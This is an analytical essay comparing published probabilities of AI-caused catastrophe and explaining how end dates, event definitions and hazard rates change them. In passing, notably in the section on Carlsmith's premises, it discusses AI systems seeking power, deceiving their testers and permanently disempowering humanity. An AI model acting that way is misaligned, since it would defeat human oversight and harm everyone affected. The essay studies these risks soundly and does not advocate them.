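# Time horizons in estimates of AI catastrophe: by 2070, by 2100, or ever

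## What the end date of a risk estimate means

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published many estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity, but these estimates cover different periods. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave about 5% for the years up to 2070. The philosopher Toby Ord gave about 10% for the hundred years after 2020. Many surveys use 2100 as the end date, and figures called "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", often have no end date. A risk estimate's horizon is the period it covers, from its start to its end date.

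Two people who agree about the danger can give different probabilities because one estimates the risk by 2070 and the other by 2120. People can also disagree about the danger and both say 10%, if one means within a decade and the other means ever.

### What has to happen before the date

Estimates also differ in the event they describe. The broadest event in common use is an existential catastrophe, which Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). This includes both extinction and a permanent loss of potential that leaves people alive. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) sorts the possibilities into four classes. Humanity may die out early, survive but never come close to the most advanced technology feasible, reach that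 level in a form that is bad beyond repair, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. In writing about AI, the usual example of a catastrophe without extinction is disempowerment, in which humans survive but AI systems outside their control permanently hold power.

Extinction is a narrower category, and forecasters like to define it by a threshold that someone could check. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament used a human population below 5,000. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point whatever happens, if only because the universe will eventually run down. The probability that humans will ever go extinct is therefore practically 100%, so a question without an end date is informative only if it asks about premature extinction or about extinction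 from a particular cause, such as AI.

Many forecasts concern a smaller disaster, one that kills about a tenth of humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this level "catastrophic" and reserves "existential" for losses from which humanity could never recover. The 2022 tournament asked about more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also used a threshold of 10% of the world population. Writers on existential risk insist on the distinction because of an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could still have descendants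 for perhaps a billion years.

Estimates with the same end date can differ a good deal depending on the event they cover. In the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of an AI-caused disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12%, four times their median of 3% for AI-caused extinction by the same date.

The meaning of an end date also depends on which moment counts as the catastrophe. Ord counts a catastrophe from the point of no return, even if the damage takes much longer to unfold. Suppose AI systems take power irreversibly in 2069 and the last humans die in 2090. By Ord's definition, an existential catastrophe has happened by 2070, although humans are not yet extinct. Greaves notes that if a catastrophe counts only when the loss is permanent, people living just after a takeover could not be certain that one had occurred, since the new regime might still fall.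 An end date could therefore pass before anyone knew whether a catastrophe had happened by then.

### Calendar windows, event-anchored windows and no end date

A calendar window ends on a fixed date or after a fixed number of years. In an early example, participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median estimate was 5% for extinction through superintelligent AI and 19% for extinction from all causes (Sandberg and Bostrom, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, 2008).

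The participants also guessed at the chances of smaller disasters. For superintelligent AI, the median was 10% for at least a million deaths, and 5% for both at least a billion deaths and extinction. For nuclear war, the median dropped from 10% for at least a billion deaths to 1% for extinction. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, though we can't confirm this from separate medians. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have stood for zero, in which case the medians are too high. This was an informal poll at a conference about catastrophes, so it is best read as a record of what that group believed in 2008.

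An event-anchored window starts when something happens. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a set of such figures in 2023. Christiano's event was the building of powerful AI, meaning AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. The probability that most humans die within ten years of that event was 20%. The probability that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years was 46%, a sum of three parts:

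- 22% for a takeover by AI systems, whether or not people die in it
- 9% for mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war, during the rapid change that AI brings
- 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia

Even this careful list mixes time horizons. Of the 22%, Christiano assigned 15 points to a takeover by AI that humans build and 7 points to a takeover "some day further down the line" by AI that earlier AI systems build. The second figure has no end date, but when a reader asked, Christiano replied that almost all the takeover probability fell within the ten years. Christiano also warned that the numbers were so rough that an estimate could be 33% one day and 66% another.

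None of these figures has a calendar date. The window closes in 2045 if powerful AI arrives in 2035, and in 2075 if it arrives in 2065. Converting the 46% into a figure for 2050 requires a separate forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, and two people who both accept the 46% may disagree about that by decades. By September 2026, Christiano was warning of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The wording suggests urgency but includes no number or date to compare with the 2023 figures.

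Some estimates have no end date. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes several figures without one: about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Read literally, such a figure is a lifetime risk, the probability that the catastrophe ever happens, but probably not every speaker means it that way. Someone who says "20%" in an interview may be thinking of the next few decades, or the lifetimes of people now alive. The event is just as loosely defined. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

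Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, discusses these numbers in light of the work of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. To avoid vague predictions, Tetlock tied each one to something measurable, set a deadline and waited. Without a deadline, the absence of a catastrophe so far can never count against a forecast of doom, because the catastrophe may still happen. Harford concedes that Tetlock's method works badly for predictions that all humans will die. Even so, a deadline lets people compare forecasts long before anyone can score them.

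### Cumulative, period and lifetime risk

A later end date can never give a lower probability for the same event, estimated by the same person at the same moment, because every future in which the catastrophe has happened by 2070 is also one in which it has happened by 2100. Harford cites a project in which AI systems, acting as forecasters, put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, which fits this rule. A later date can add anything from nothing to a great deal to the probability.

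A broader event can never be less likely than a narrower one with the same end date. Together with the rule for dates, this means a person's figure for existential catastrophe by 2100 must be at least as high as their figure for extinction by 2050. The rules don't rank extinction by 2100 against existential catastrophe by 2070, because the first has a later end date but the second is a broader event. The Oxford survey's 5% and Carlsmith's 5% differ in roughly this way. Carlsmith's window ends thirty years earlier, but his event includes disempowerment as well as extinction, so we can't tell from the matching figures who was more worried.

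Cumulative risk, period risk and lifetime risk are easy to confuse. Cumulative risk is the probability that the catastrophe has happened by a given date. Period risk is the probability that it happens within one period, such as a century, given that it has not happened before. Lifetime risk is the probability that it ever happens. The table shows all three for an imaginary forecaster.

| Period | Period risk | Chance of getting that far safely | Probability added | Cumulative risk at the end |
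|---|---|---|---|---|
| First century | 10% | 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Second century | 5% | 90.0% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Third century | 2% | 85.5% | 1.7% | 16.2% |
| All later time | 10% | 83.8% | 8.4% | 24.6% |

Each entry under "probability added" is the period risk multiplied by the chance of getting that far. The second century has a period risk of 5% but adds only 4.5 points, because in one case out of ten the catastrophe has already happened. The general formula multiplies the chances of survival and subtracts the product from one:

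cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the period risks. With the first three rows this gives 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 16.2%. Simply adding the four period risks would give 27%, which is too high, since humanity can lose its future only once.

This forecaster could truthfully answer "10%", "14.5%", "16.2%" or "24.6%" to a question about the risk, depending on the question's end date, if any. The last figure, the lifetime risk, depends heavily on the bottom row, which covers all time after the first three hundred years. If the forecaster changed that row to zero, the lifetime risk would fall to 16.2%, but every figure with an end date within the three hundred years would stay the same.

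### Fixed dates and moving windows

A calendar window can end on a fixed date, as in "by 2070", or run for a fixed length, as in "in the next 100 years". A window with a fixed end date gets shorter as time passes. "By 2070" covered 49 years in 2021 and covers about 43 at the end of 2026. The Oxford participants' "before 2100" covered more than 91 years in the summer of 2008 and now covers 73. The end date of "the next 100 years" depends on when the phrase is used.

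Suppose someone thinks that every year, AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if it hasn't already caused one. (This yearly chance is called a hazard rate.) In 2021, this person would have estimated a 4.8% chance of catastrophe by 2070. At the end of 2026, their estimate would be 4.2%, because fewer years remain, even though their views haven't changed. Their estimate for the next 100 years would be 9.5% both times. So a forecaster who said 5% by 2070 in 2021 and still says 5% today has become somewhat more pessimistic about each remaining year.

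Moving windows are also sometimes misreported. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", which ends in September 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the statement correctly but a few lines later describes it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", which shortens ten years to a little over four at most. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the decade, only about four percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, so the error more than doubles the stated near-term risk. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits the time period.

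Longer windows have the same problem to a lesser degree. Ord's hundred years run from 2020 to 2120, and Hadshar warns that Ord's figures are therefore not directly comparable with the tournament's forecasts for 2100.

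## Two estimates with fixed end dates: Carlsmith's 2070 and Ord's century

Carlsmith and Ord both explained how they reached their figures, so a reader can see where each calculation uses the end date and what would change if the date were different. Carlsmith's explanation is more detailed.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his 2021 report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. In the post that released it, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described its views as rough, unstable and his own, not the foundation's. The report is about what he calls APS systems, AI with three properties:

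- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is reasonably accurate about what it would gain from having power over people.

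Carlsmith worries that an APS system with the wrong objectives would have a reason to seek power, since power helps with almost any objective. He divides the route to catastrophe into six premises, all of which have to come true by 2070, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
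| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
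| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40% lower the total the most. One concerns the difficulty of building safe systems. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to make an AI that never seeks power, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to make one that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters. He expected ordinary testing to catch many problems unless the AI actively deceived its testers. The other premise concerns the step from damage to disempowerment. He noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of everyone permanently losing control.

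One objection to long chains of probabilities is that people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so a longer chain tends to produce a lower answer whatever the truth is. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing his argument into three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think the check proved much, because by then he was used to thinking with the original six premises. He also pointed out that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for that.

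Carlsmith's 5% is a rough estimate. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

### What the year 2070 does in the calculation

Carlsmith chose 2070 to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He did not expect anything special to happen in that year. He wrote that his main arguments don't depend on when APS systems arrive, although the timing affects how much we can learn about them from today's AI.

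The numbers do depend on the date, and Carlsmith stressed that they are for 2070 in particular. Later dates would raise them, he wrote, and so would assuming that sufficiently advanced systems get built. He didn't say by how much, but his own premises give a partial answer. The first premise is a forecast about timing. Its 65% leaves a 35% chance that APS systems are not feasible by 2070, and the calculation treats all of those futures as safe, even if catastrophe strikes in 2071. Dividing by the first premise removes them:

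5.1% ÷ 0.65 = 7.9%

The 7.9% figure is the probability of catastrophe by 2070, given that APS systems become feasible by then. A reader in 2026 who considers that premise settled and accepts the other five probabilities should start from 7.9% rather than 5%.

The 7.9% still includes a deadline. If APS systems become feasible in 2068, a catastrophe counts only if humanity loses control within about two years. Without a deadline for the catastrophe, the figure would be higher. The Future Fund, a grantmaker that ran an essay prize on AI risk in 2022, asked how likely an existential catastrophe is if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, but set no date for the catastrophe. An answer to that question is not comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, and only roughly comparable with the 7.9%.

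A later end date would also leave more time for safety research. When Carlsmith gave 40% to the premise about difficulty, he remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress. Systems that arrive in the 2090s might therefore be safer than those that arrive in the 2040s, and if so, the later decades would add less to the total.

### Carlsmith's later statements

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate for 2070 had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new probabilities for the six premises, but changes to the first two alone can't explain the increase. If he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and changed nothing else, his estimate would have been 7.9%. Certainty about the incentives to build and deploy them as well would have raised it to 9.9%. So he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises.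 Timing may still have been part of the reason, because systems that arrive earlier have more years before 2070 in which to go wrong, which raises the probabilities of the later premises too.

An October 2023 *Summary* of a shorter version of the argument still uses the 2070 date, reporting that Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that people will be able to build such systems by then. In a November 2025 post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith described himself as substantially more worried about existential risk from misaligned AI than the median person at Anthropic, the AI company he was about to join. He gave no probability or date with that comparison, so it doesn't show whether his figure for 2070 had changed again.

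### Ord's 10%

Ord's 10% is for an existential catastrophe caused by "unaligned AI". In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explained it as the product of about a 50% chance that humans create something more intelligent than humanity within the century and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity fails to stay in charge of its future.

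Ord based the 50% partly on his own knowledge of the field and partly on surveys, in which AI experts and the public gave about the same answer. For the 20%, he pointed out that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful, so he thought it hard to justify more than an 80% chance of success.

Koehler objected that 20% is a strong claim about a disaster that humanity would cause itself and that nobody wants. Ord partly agreed. If the danger were obvious enough, he said, one would hope that nobody would finish building the system. But he expected the arguments to stay uncertain, so that some people would put the risk at 2% and others at 50%. Those with the lowest estimates would then tend to be the ones who go ahead, especially under economic or military pressure. This seems to me the stronger half of his case for the 20%, since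 it explains how people could still take a risk that most consider unacceptable.

Ord didn't regard the 10% as precise. He told Wiblin and colleagues that someone who said 2% would not be far from him, because in such an uncertain area a little evidence can shift an estimate by a factor of five. Some critics are much further away. Aird's 2020 database of existential risk estimates includes a direct reply to Ord by James Fodor, who gave 0.05% for the same hundred years, so different end dates can't explain the 200-fold gap. Fodor considered only one pathway to catastrophe and offered the number mainly to show how far he disagreed.

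### The century's risk by source

Ord made similar estimates for other dangers. The table combines the figures in Aird's database with those in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, and leaves out one risk that Ord put at 1 in a billion.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
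| Other human-made risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| **Ord's total** | **1 in 6** |

AI is the largest risk in the table for the century. The listed risks add up to 19.0%, but that sum is too high, as it was for the period risks of successive centuries. If the risks are independent, multiplying the chances of surviving each one gives a total risk of 17.8%, close to Ord's rounded 1 in 6 (16.7%). Without AI, the same calculation gives 8.7%. Eliminating the 10% risk from AI would therefore lower the total by only about 9 percentage points, because another catastrophe would occur before 2120 in some of the futures saved from AI.

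Ord cautions in his caption that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so the risk from AI could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even that range surprisingly precise for such a topic. It also points out that Ord never defines "unaligned AI" exactly. He mostly discusses an AI that seizes control, but also mentions a slow slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. It is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes the last two.

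### Ord's figure for the whole future

Ord also gave a figure with no end date. Aird's database records it as about a 1 in 2 chance that humanity "avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfils its potential". Ord took fulfilling its potential to mean achieving something close to the best future open to humanity.

Together with the 1 in 6, this figure says something about the time after 2120. Humanity has a 5 in 6 chance of getting through the first hundred years. For the overall chance of success to be 1 in 2, the chance of success after that must be

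(1/2) ÷ (5/6) = 3/5

Ord's figures imply a 40% chance of failure after 2120 if humanity survives until then. Since humanity has a five in six chance of reaching 2120 safely on his estimate, the period after 2120 adds 33 percentage points to the total risk, twice as much as the first century.

Some of that failure might not be catastrophe, because humanity could avoid every disaster and still end up with a future well short of the best one. If a quarter of the futures without a catastrophe turned out that way, the risk of catastrophe after 2120 would be 20% rather than 40%. Ord's two figures therefore put the lifetime risk from all causes between 1 in 6 and 1 in 2. The range for AI alone is wider in relative terms, from 10% if AI adds no risk after 2120 to about 43% if it causes all the later failure.

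Ord's figures show that he expected the danger to fall. At a steady 1 in 6 per century, humanity's chance of survival would drop below one half during the fourth century and keep falling. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a period this dangerous could last only a few centuries, because humanity would either bring the risk down or fail.

### What Ord means by a risk budget

Ord uses the phrase "risk budget" for all of humanity's future, not one century. In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted in *What is existential security*, he calls for "a strict risk budget over our entire future" that each generation spends with great care. Such a budget is a limit on the risk humanity should accept, whereas the table of sources is an estimate of the risk it faces.

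Ord's example starts with a risk of 1% per century. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If each century instead cut the risk by a tenth, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%

The total risk over all time is then about 9.5%, of which 1 percentage point falls in the first century. Ord's estimate for the present century alone, 1 in 6 (about 17%), is higher than that total.

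A limit for a single century depends on how quickly the risk falls in later centuries. If the risk halved every century, it could be about 4.9% in the first and the total over all time would still be 9.5%. The risk doesn't have to keep falling forever. *What is existential security* gives the example of a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

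### Ord's view in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of his numbers had "moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the changes for AI were mixed. In his view, competition between the largest technology companies had made matters worse, and new interest from governments had made them better. He saw both good and bad effects in the shift to language models. Unlike the game-playing systems that led the field when he wrote the book, these models were not agents by nature, but he expected that people would be able to turn them into powerful agents.

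This statement was weaker than it may sound, because Ord added that he had usually rounded his figures to the nearest factor of 10. Such rounding turns anything between about 3% and 32% into 1 in 10. Carlsmith's estimate doubled between 2021 and 2022, but it would have stayed the same if rounded this way.

### Comparing the two estimates

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI that seeks power permanently disempowers humanity | "Unaligned AI" destroys humanity's potential |
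| Period | 2021 to 2070 | 2020 to 2120 |
| Chance that the AI arrives in time | 65% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 7.9% | 20% |
| Overall risk | 5.1% | 10% |

Ord's figure is higher than Carlsmith's, but the extra fifty years in his window don't seem to explain why. He gave the AI a lower chance of arriving by 2120 than Carlsmith gave it of arriving by 2070, perhaps partly because they had different milestones in mind. Carlsmith's APS system has to beat the best humans only at some important tasks, while Ord was asking about something more intelligent than humanity.

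The difference between the two estimates comes entirely from the chance of catastrophe after arrival. Carlsmith's 65% chance of arrival combined with Ord's 20% chance of catastrophe after arrival would give an overall risk of 13%, while Ord's 50% combined with Carlsmith's 7.9% would give 4%. The end date may still explain part of the gap, since Carlsmith's 7.9% excludes catastrophes after 2070. Ord's more demanding milestone may also contribute, if more capable AI is harder to control.

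The two estimates cover similar but not identical events. Neither requires extinction, and Ord said in the interview that he was not claiming AI was an extinction risk. Both allow that a future in which humans willingly share power with AI, or hand it over, might not be a catastrophe. Carlsmith considered only disempowerment that people didn't intend. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast episode about the book, Ord said that humanity's "rightful heirs" might include digital beings, if they could fulfil its potential. Carlsmith explicitly excluded catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, but Ord's figure may or may not include them.

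Both figures take future work on safety into account. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to serve as warnings, and his probabilities allow for governments and companies responding to them. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that humanity had a decent chance of "getting our act together" within the century, so that risk from all causes would start to fall. Someone who expects less safety work than they did should give a higher number for the same end date.

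In 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% by 2070, which implies more than 10% by 2120 as well. If Ord's "unaligned AI" covers at least the catastrophes Carlsmith had in mind, then Carlsmith was more pessimistic in 2022 than Ord had been in 2020, even though his original estimate of 5% was lower than Ord's 10%.

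## Converting one horizon into another with hazard rates

Carlsmith's estimate covers 49 years and Ord's covers 100, so a reader has to convert one to the other's time horizon before comparing them. The usual way to do this uses the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time if none has happened yet. The idea comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics about how long patients, machines and species last.

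### From hazard to probability

Write h(t) for the hazard rate at time t. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. If the rate is constant, H is the rate multiplied by the length of the period. If the rate changes, H is the area under the graph of h(t). The probability that the catastrophe happens within the period is then

P = 1 − exp(−H)

where exp(−H) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −H. It is the chance of getting through the period safely.

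*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing down AI, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. This adds up to H = 0.12, which the formula converts to a probability of about 11.3%. Compounding a 1% risk over twelve months gives 11.4%. The results differ because the formula divides the year into infinitely many tiny steps instead of twelve. The chance of surviving a very short step of length Δt is 1 − h(t)Δt, and the product of these chances approaches exp(−H) as the steps get shorter.

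Hazards, unlike probabilities, can be summed over successive periods, because survival chances multiply and their exponents therefore add. The cumulative hazard H is not a probability and can be larger than 1. Gan's main scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to an H of 1.386.

| Cumulative hazard H | Probability P |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% |
| 1 | 63.2% |
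| 2 | 86.5% |
| 3 | 95.0% |

When risks are small, H and P are nearly equal, so adding up the probabilities causes little error. The gap becomes large once H is near 1.

The probability P depends only on the total hazard H in the period, not on its timing within the period. A hazard of 0.01 a year for ten years gives the same P as a hazard of 0.1 in one of those years and none in the other nine. A forecaster's single probability for a period therefore determines H for that period, but not how the hazard is spread within it or what the hazard is afterwards. Converting the probability to another period requires assumptions about both.

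### Assuming a constant rate

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. Then H = hT for a period of T years, and solving the formula for h gives

h = −ln(1 − P)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm. With h in hand, we can work out the probability for any other length of time.

Aird used a constant rate to compare figures for different periods in his database of existential risk estimates. One entry is W. Wells's 2009 estimate of a 0.3% to 0.4% chance of human extinction per year. Aird took the midpoint, 0.35%, and converted it to 29.6% per century, which is 1 − 0.9965¹⁰⁰. Multiplying by 100 would have given 35%.

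He also converted long periods into shorter ones. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more, which becomes 6.9% per century. That conversion assumes a constant rate of risk. If Leslie thought that most of the danger lay in the first hundred years, the right figure for that century would be much closer to 30%. The database's mean for total risk, 18.2% per century, averages these converted figures, so it partly reflects the same assumption. Bostrom's 2002 estimate of at least 25% has no end date, so the spreadsheet has no T to divide by and shows an error.

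People convert estimates of nuclear risk in the same way. Marginal Revolution's *What is the Probability of a Nuclear War?* (2019), a post on an economics blog, started from a yearly probability of 1.17%, taken from Luisa Rodriguez's survey of expert predictions and models. Over the 75-year life of a child born that year, this compounds to nearly 60%.

### The matching yearly rates of Carlsmith and Ord

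The constant-rate formula gives a surprising result for the two estimates of AI risk:

- Carlsmith: −ln(0.95)/49 = 0.105% a year
- Ord: −ln(0.90)/100 = 0.105% a year

On this measure, Carlsmith and Ord agree almost exactly. Carlsmith's rate gives a 9.9% risk over a century, and Ord's gives 5.0% over 49 years. But the agreement is a coincidence, because they disagreed about both the chance that the AI arrives and the danger if it does. Multiplying their estimates and spreading the results over different numbers of years happens to produce nearly the same annual rate. The agreement also disappears with Carlsmith's 2022 revision, because a risk of more than 10% over the 48 years to 2070 implies more than 0.22% a year, over twice Ord's rate. Over a century, that would be a risk of about 20% or more.

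The constant rate looks even worse over longer periods:

| Period at 0.105% a year | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% |
| 500 years | 41% |
| 1,000 years | 65% |
| 2,000 years | 88% |
| 10,000 years | 99.997% |

At this rate, the catastrophe would come after about 950 years on average and would be practically certain eventually. Ord can't have believed this, since he gave humanity about an even chance of fulfilling its potential. Carlsmith gave no open-ended estimate, but his six premises don't imply that catastrophe is inevitable.

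The constant rate also misplaces the risk within the original windows. It puts about 1 percentage point of Carlsmith's 5% in the first ten years, as much as in any later decade. But in his argument, catastrophe can happen only after someone has built and deployed APS systems, so the early 2020s should carry much less of the risk than the 2050s or 2060s.

### One figure for the century, several for the long run

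Suppose all we know is that a forecaster puts the risk for the next hundred years at 10%. The forecaster might hold any of these views:

- **Steady risk.** The risk is 10% in every century, for as long as humanity lasts.
- **Unknown risk.** There is a 50% chance that the world is dangerous, with a risk of 20% in every century, and a 50% chance that it is completely safe.
- **One dangerous century.** The risk is 10% in this century and zero afterwards.

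| View | 1 century | 3 centuries | 10 centuries | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady risk | 10% | 27% | 65% | 100% |
| Unknown risk | 10% | 24% | 45% | 50% |
| One dangerous century | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The ten-century figure for the unknown risk is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 44.6%. The cumulative risk stays below 50% over any number of centuries, because half of the probability is on a world where the catastrophe doesn't happen.

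The 10% figure alone cannot distinguish these views. Even a perfect record of the next hundred years wouldn't show which is right, since under each view the century has a 90% chance of passing safely. Asking the forecaster for a second end date would help a good deal. Over three centuries, the probability of catastrophe is 10% under the dangerous-century view and 24% and 27% under the other two, but distinguishing those two from each other takes a much longer period.

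### Why the average rate falls when nothing happens

With the unknown risk, the chance of catastrophe per century falls over time even though neither of the two possible worlds changes, because survival is evidence against the dangerous world. After one safe century, the probability of the dangerous world drops from 50% to 44%, since a fifth of the futures in that world would already have ended in disaster. The risk for the second century is 20% of that, or 8.9%. After ten safe centuries, the dangerous world has a probability of less than 10%, and the risk for the next century is 1.9%.

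*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this point to criticise conversions like the one for nuclear war. An article had taken experts' estimate of around a 1% risk for the next year and concluded that the risk over 100 years was above 50%. That calculation treats the 1% like the known bias of a coin. If we know a coin is fair, even a million heads in a row should not change our minds about the next toss. But an expert who says 1% is expressing uncertainty, and would probably give a lower number after fifty years of peace.

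The essay compares two models that both start with a 5% annual chance of nuclear war. If the rate is known and fixed, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century is only 0.6%. If the estimate is revised after each peaceful year, the chance is 17%. The author picked 5% to make the contrast vivid. With inputs the author considered more realistic, the chance of war within the century is 76% with the fixed rate and 57% with the revisable one. The correction matters, but it still leaves nuclear war more likely than not.

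In the discussion below the essay, a commenter gave the example of two coins, one that always lands heads and one that is fair. We toss one of them repeatedly without knowing which it is, and we lose on the first tails. Each head makes it more likely that we hold the harmless coin, and the chance of ever losing can't be higher than our initial probability of holding the fair one. Another commenter asked about converting a risk per century into a risk per year. For the unknown risk described earlier, the average rate starts at 0.112% a year, slightly more than the 0.105% that the constant-rate formula gives for the same 10%. In this example, the formula's error is small when we convert to a shorter period and becomes large only when we extrapolate far beyond the original one.

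Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, worked out the mathematics for a whole range of possible rates. Suppose the true rate is constant but could be anything between zero and some maximum K, with every value equally likely. The chance of surviving to time t, averaged over these possibilities, is

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt)

After a long time, exp(−Kt) is close to zero, so S(t) is roughly 1/(Kt) and the average hazard rate is roughly 1/t. Something that has lasted a thousand years then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in the next year, and something that has lasted ten thousand years has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. Ord stresses that this average can fall even if the thing has not become any sturdier, because we have learned from its survival that it was probably sturdy to begin with.

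If K is chosen so that the risk for the first century is 10%, the risk after ten centuries is 59%, compared with 65% at a known constant rate. After a hundred centuries, the chance of having survived is 4.7% with the uncertain rate and 0.003% with the known one. The risk still approaches 100%, because every rate in the range except zero eventually leads to disaster. The unknown risk in the table levels off at 50% only because a completely safe world has a nonzero probability there.

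The lowest rate we consider possible therefore strongly affects the risk over the very long run. A comment on another forum post, *The discount rate is not zero*, cites the climate economist Martin Weitzman for a similar result, that high discount rates drop out of the average over time and leave the lowest plausible one. If the safe world in our example had a risk of 1% per century instead of zero, the average rate would eventually settle near 1% and the lifetime risk would be 100%, but the risk for the first century would rise by only half a percentage point.

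### Where a constant rate works: natural risks

A constant rate is a good approximation for dangers that have long existed and are not changing much. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are the standard examples. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, to put an upper limit on the natural extinction rate.

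They asked how likely such a long record of survival would be at different rates of natural extinction. At 1 in 14,000 per year, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so they ruled out higher rates almost completely. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would be about one in ten, so they considered the true rate likely to be lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Ord gave a best guess of about 1 in 10,000 per century in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *How can we save the world?* (2021).

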